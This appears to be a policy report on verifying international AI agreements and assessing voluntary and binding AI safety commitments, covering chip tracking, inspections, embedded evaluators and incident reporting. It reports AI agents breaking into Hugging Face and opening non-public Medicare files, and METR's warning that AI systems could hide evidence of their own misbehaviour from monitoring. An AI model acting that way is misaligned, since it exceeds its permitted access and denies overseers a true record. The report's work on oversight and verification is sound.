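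*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the developer's models and outputs were produced in the way it claims, that they pass the agreed tests, that the developer has declared everything its known data centres did, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A country that wanted to cheat would choose the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks and 30% in the fourth, that country has a 30% chance of being caught. The four tasks don't cover incident reports.

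Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In the two-country example from the case for a treaty, a country gained 7 by cheating and 6 by keeping its word. If getting caught would reduce its payoff by 5, a detection chance of more than 20% is enough to deter it. But inspectors have to catch violations early, because other states will find it hard to punish a country that already has the more powerful model.

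*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the co-operation they need. Governments can use some without permission, others require access to the suspected country, and the rest depend on agreed rules for chips. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it reveals | What the inspected side exposes | Readiness |
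|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state or company admits to | What it chooses to declare | Ready |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about, including hidden incidents | Anything staff know | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Little to satellites; electricity records | In use, weak for small sites |
| Chip registers and location checks | Who owns chips and roughly where they are | Purchases and sites | Partly ready |
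| On-site inspection | Number and layout of chips; documents | Security arrangements, perhaps trade secrets | Well tried in arms control |
| Records from chips and attached devices | What the machines computed | Models, data and code, unless the devices protect them | Mostly unbuilt |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training, tests, incidents and decisions | Much of what an employee sees | Pilots since October 2026 |

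### Declarations and insiders

The other methods work best when inspectors have a declaration to check. A state would list its data centres and large training runs, much as members of the IAEA list their nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. A false declaration can still help other governments, because it is often easier to prove that a data centre was left off the list than to prove what it was used for.

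Insiders can reveal what a declaration leaves out. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a banned training run has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if 20 know. A government can lower both figures by picking loyal staff and monitoring their messages. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that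 inspectors interview staff regularly and in person, so that employees do not have to find a safe way to make contact.

### A training run seen from above

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 calculations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022. One chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 calculations during the run, so the company needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 MW.

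The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes. The limits in its last column come from laws and from treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Calculations | Chips | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | Ban in two published proposals |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | California's definition of a frontier model |
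| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.04 MW | MIRI's limit on later stages of training |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. A site built for the 10^26 training run would therefore be visible, but one built for the 10^25 run probably would not. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A 10 MW site has rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building. At 1 MW the equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and at 0.1 MW the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

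The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may find smaller ones with their own images. A state may also be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example.

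Electricity records can help a state find data centres, which use about the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have equally steady demand, and inspectors need the electricity company's co-operation. False alarms are also a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 lawful sites, governments would have ten false alarms to investigate each time they used it.

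Even when a data centre is correctly identified, satellite images can't show whether its owner is training a banned model or running an online shop. A company could also do the 4 MW run inside a declared 40 MW site without changing the building's appearance.

### Why the size of a run tells inspectors less over time

MIRI's draft restricts research because training methods keep improving. Those improvements also make training runs harder to detect. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 40 MW to train today would need about 13 MW in a year and 4.5 MW in two, which is below what satellites can reliably detect. Newer chips also do more calculations for the same power, so the site would shrink even faster.

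Governments could lower the legal limit as methods improve, but they would then have many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which counts only buildings whose owners call them data centres.

Later stages of training weaken the measure further. After the main run, developers train the model on human feedback and practice problems, which can add a great deal of ability for relatively little computing. A group that downloads an open model can start at this stage and never do a large run. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 calculations to cover this stage, but under the same assumptions, 29 chips drawing 40 kW would be enough to reach it. Millions of ordinary businesses each use that much electricity.

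Limits on computing are most useful for finding the few organisations that can do the largest training runs. They are less useful for judging what a particular model can do, so governments would need to test the models too.

### Following the chips

Governments might find it easier to track chips from the factory than to search for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A register could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, but it would reveal how many chips each customer buys, which companies treat as a commercial secret.

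Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think better records would account for most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example and all had one owner, they could do 34 runs of 10^26 calculations each at the same time. Many probably belong to small, lawful owners, but nobody can confirm this from public records.

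A register also has to show that chips stay where they should be. One method times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. A chip can delay its reply but cannot send it faster than light allows, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new but not invasive, and site visits as well established but invasive. Governments could try such checks while enforcing export controls, before a treaty depends on them.

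Inspectors on site can count chips, see how they are connected, read documents and question staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this kind of access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. For example, inspectors cannot easily tell what a running chip is computing, but they can easily confirm that a chip is switched off. The parties could therefore require a state to cut power to a site if the state cannot show that the site is following the rules.

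States let others check their compliance only if they think the danger justifies it, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from earlier security agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspected state may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a wrong accusation embarrasses the accuser and invites one in return. An AI agreement would probably work better with routine inspections that don't imply an accusation.

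### Records from the machines

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out what a chip is computing. Security features built into the chip can log its work. Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, can copy the data passing between chips. Sensors such as power meters can measure how hard the chips are working.

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and could use these copies to back up their account of a training run. An inspector could choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for each on trusted machines, starting from the saved copy, and check that the result matches the next copy. If the developer had misreported 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one misreported interval.

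The inspector would also compare the declared work with the total estimated from the power meters. The 29,000-chip site can do 10^26 calculations in 100 days, so if the meters are uncertain by 10%, the developer could hide a run of 10^25 calculations.

This method could also show which model the developer tested. A company might send one version to a testing institute and sell another, and a record of the exact version on its servers would reveal the difference. The method would not show whether the test was any good.

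If checks relied on security features in AI chips, China would have to trust features it did not build, because American companies design most advanced AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a whole group of machines and the outside world. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of the data crossing that connection, a short code that changes if the data change. They could later use it to check whether a developer's records were genuine. Other tools would still have to interpret the data, and the method does not look for undeclared data centres.

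The most intrusive proposals would examine the content that chips process. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan all prompts and answers on monitored chips for signs of banned research. Such a system would expose the private conversations of millions of customers, and a government could use it to watch its critics. It would also miss research in small secret data centres, though it could make the results of that research harder to use in large monitored ones.

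Baker and colleagues think states could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation. They expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, though they found a plausible answer to each problem they identified. Their working paper has not had formal peer review, and nobody has tested most of these tools against a determined state.

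Officials need different records to investigate incidents. According to Xinhua, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested to the Security Council in September that companies should have to share full agent traces, the logs of everything an agent did. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company in July. Such logs would let officials compare a company's report with what happened. But METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

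Courts can sometimes obtain records that inspectors can't. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute the number, but an American court can order it to hand over the records. A foreign government would usually have to ask for help to get them.

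### Evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators at Anthropic access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a model during training, ask staff about incidents and compare a safety report with the evidence behind it.

Amodei had said publicly that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

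Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

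Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. In September Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as something evaluators need.

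OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. It may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

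Some researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

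Staff also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them told CNBC they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

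It is too early to judge what embedding adds. METR's publications up to 5 November include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found new weaknesses. But METR was already doing both kinds of work before the pledges. In February and March it had also assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement on whether redactions affected its conclusions, a practice other evaluators could easily copy.

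Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. The arrangement is even weaker as a check on a treaty, because Beijing would have to trust an American non-profit that an American company selected. Companies that worry about a non-profit taking secrets to a competitor would be unlikely to accept Chinese officials instead. Embedded evaluators could more plausibly report to their own country's regulator, which would then answer to other governments for its companies.

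### Checking a credit model

A developer can train the loan model on a single server, which no satellite or chip register would pick up. But the model's decisions affect identifiable people in country C, and the bank there keeps records of those decisions. The main check is an audit of those records and of what happened to applicants.

C's supervisor could run 10,000 past applications through the model that the bank says it uses. If the scores differed from those in the bank's files, the bank must have used another version or changed the results. The supervisor could then compare approval rates between groups. Suppose the bank approved 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The women's approval rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that American employment regulators use as a rough warning sign in hiring. Differences in income or debts, rather than discrimination, might explain the gap,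 so the supervisor would next compare men and women with similar finances.

Errors are harder to measure because the bank knows which borrowers failed to repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The supervisor can get some evidence by submitting pairs of test applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex.

New York's financial regulator did an audit of this kind after customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank for explaining its decisions poorly.

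C can do most of this work without help from A, because the bank, the records and the injured customers are all in C. It needs A's co-operation mainly to find out why the model treats people differently, since the developer has the training data.

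## Have voluntary commitments changed what companies do?

C's supervisor can audit the bank because C's law lets it demand records. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from companies that promised to disclose it. Governments have obtained several rounds of such promises since 2023. If companies have kept them, shared standards may not need to be legally binding.

| Commitment | Companies involved | Who gets the evidence | Penalty for a breach |
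|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | The public | None |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | 20 organisations in the first round of reports | The OECD, which publishes it | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act, since August 2026 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six | Each company's outside auditor and board | None |
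| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine or ten at signing | The public, for some test results | None |

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

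Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had one. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that did not. xAI had published only a draft, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the quality of all 12 frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 52%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Nearly all the companies failed to give a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or the level of capability at which they would pause development, although these thresholds were central to what they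 had promised in Seoul.

SaferAI graded what companies wrote, but a company can write a good framework and ignore it. An early test of what companies do came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report on its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, so Google faced critics but not what Bovens calls a forum.

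### The Hiroshima code

The G7's code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, and sharing information about incidents with governments and other companies. Companies do not sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire on how they follow it, and the OECD publishes the answers.

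Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. They all answered the same questions, so the OECD could compare their answers and see, for example, that testing for weaknesses was common while tools for marking AI-generated content were less mature.

But the OECD neither grades the answers nor checks them against what companies do. A company may report an incident procedure it has never used. The reports therefore show which practices companies are willing to describe in public, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate of compliance. Companies can also decline to take part without penalty.

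### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code is voluntary in a narrower sense, because companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. The code is one way to meet those duties. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, assess each model before release, normally bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but it still has to show another way that it complies.

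Mistral promised in Seoul to produce a framework but missed the deadline. The code requires it to produce one for any model that poses systemic risk and give it to an authority that can ask for changes.

Companies send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports but have to publish only summaries, and only when these help to reduce risk. This makes it easier for companies to be candid, but it also means that no independent group can score compliance with the code the way SaferAI scored the frameworks. The AI Office also promised to be lenient during the first year with signatories that acted in good faith, so a company could have fallen short without breaking the rules.

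### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court or regulator can enforce it.

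The accord is too new for anyone to have measured compliance, but companies made eight similar promises to President Biden in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on those promises with a detailed rubric, based only on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

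A zero here means the company published nothing the researchers could credit. Some of the 11 companies may guard their weights well but say little about it, since describing a security system can help a thief. The accord's best feature is that an auditor with access to a company could check how well it guards its weights. The benefit to others depends on whether auditors publish what they find.

### The Paris Declaration

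The Paris Call, a declaration that Emmanuel Macron's government brokered on 9 November, is the newest of the five and the only one that states and companies signed together. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which many rules do not cover.

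Qualifications weaken some of these commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that it need not start. The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers only acknowledge the risk that someone could remove the safeguards from such models.

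Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. EU law already requires this, but the main federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary, so a company there has few federal standards to comply with.

Governments' firmest promise was to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. They were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but setting no deadline. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, and outsiders will be able to see whether they have done so.

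It is harder than it should be to say who signed.

| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says the text is still open to new supporters, which may account for some of the differences. The Dutch list probably includes Japan by mistake. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that the Japanese government decided not to join, and that its chief cabinet secretary did not want to prejudge any particular approach. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said she would encourage other countries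 to make effective use of the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched.

The copies of the text also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where participants want immediate results. The Canadian version omits the word, perhaps because the Canadian government posted an earlier draft.

The missing signatories matter more than the discrepancies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. xAI is on neither list. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so of the leading American developers only OpenAI and Anthropic accepted both. More heads of government have signed since, but signatures from countries without frontier laboratories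 change little about what the laboratories do.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has no enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which gave companies low marks, still signed as a representative of civil society, so the group evidently thinks the declaration is worth having.

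### The 84 days after the Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agent opened non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. None of OpenAI's earlier promises set a deadline for telling anyone. The Hiroshima code calls for companies to share information about incidents with governments but sets no deadline either, so reporting after 84 days is consistent with it.

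The EU code and California's frontier law, SB 53, do set deadlines, which run from the day the company learns of the incident. The last column shows when a report would have been due if OpenAI had noticed the incident on the first day.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 20 June |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 23 June |
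| EU code | Death | 10 days | 28 June |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 3 July |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 19 June |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 3 July |

OpenAI may have noticed the incident much later than 18 June. A report on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August, and a five-day deadline only if it had discovered it on or after 5 September. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. Regulators could reduce this weakness by also requiring companies to keep logs and review them at fixed intervals.

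It is unclear whether either deadline applied, since an intrusion that hurts nobody may not count as a reportable incident. The European Commission could argue that the five-day rule covers the intrusion, because serious breaches under the code include cyberattacks. California's law would probably cover it only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

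Even a report filed on time would have gone to other governments, because neither the EU code nor California's rules require companies to tell Australia. Under the EU code, companies report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. In California, they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A law that binds a company in its home country can still leave a foreign victim dependent on goodwill to learn of an incident. A shared standard for reporting incidents would have to include the harmed country among the recipients.

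### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. No government had asked for this pledge. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while rivals pressed ahead would not help anyone.

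In the two-country example from the case for a treaty, a country that adopted limits alone lost 4. Anthropic's stated reason applies the same argument to companies. Keeping the pledge had also required little sacrifice until then, since Anthropic's safeguards had not yet forced a pause. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each company can therefore cite the others as a reason to loosen its own limits.

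Anthropic's reason is plausible but also convenient, and outsiders cannot tell how much competition influenced the decision. The change is in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. But companies set those thresholds themselves, and no body exists to rule on whether Anthropic broke the promise.

California's law would not have stopped the change either. It lets a large developer alter its published framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore provides the first half of accountability, an explanation to the public, but does not make the company keep a commitment to pause.

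### What promises have achieved

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to real changes. Before the Seoul meeting, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a frontier safety framework. Ten months after the meeting, 12 companies in the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one. No legislature could have reached companies in four countries that quickly. The frameworks also share ideas, such as tests for specific dangerous abilities and stronger safeguards for models that have them, so a regulator who has learned to read one can read another.

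Some of the promises then became law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU code contains similar provisions. Legislators could write these rules with some confidence because several companies already worked this way and would have had difficulty arguing that it was impossible. Cihon expected technical standards to spread in the same way.

A public promise can also acquire legal force later. In 2012 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises. The settlement was binding, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that misrepresents its safety practices to customers takes a similar risk.

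The effect of signing is less clear, since careful companies may have been more willing to sign. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, in which a panel of experts graded eight companies on their safety practices, allows a rough comparison. Among the companies that signed in Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got grades in the C range. The other three, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, got grades in the D range, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and eight companies are too few to prove much. But if signing had changed conduct a great deal, xAI, Meta and Zhipu should have scored clearly higher than DeepSeek and Alibaba.

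### What binding rules have achieved

Italy's privacy regulator showed that a law can change what a company does within weeks. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after it had explained its use of personal data, let people object to it and added an age check. It could have made these changes earlier without an order. The regulator needed no new AI law because it was willing to enforce the GDPR.

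A binding rule that nobody enforces can achieve less than a voluntary promise. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Researchers from Cornell and elsewhere sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%. By comparison, 12 of 20 companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Not all the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or in breach.

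Frontier developers have been subject to binding rules only briefly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute resembles the one over Google's Seoul commitments, but California's attorney general can take this one to court. The state's suit against OpenAI in November shows that it is prepared to sue.

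Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California.

No fine is publicly known, but the Commission's new powers began only four months ago, which is too soon to expect one. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened its first cases in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later. At that pace, a case opened on the day the new powers began would lead to a fine in September 2027. Models on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, so the Commission's first cases will probably concern newer models.
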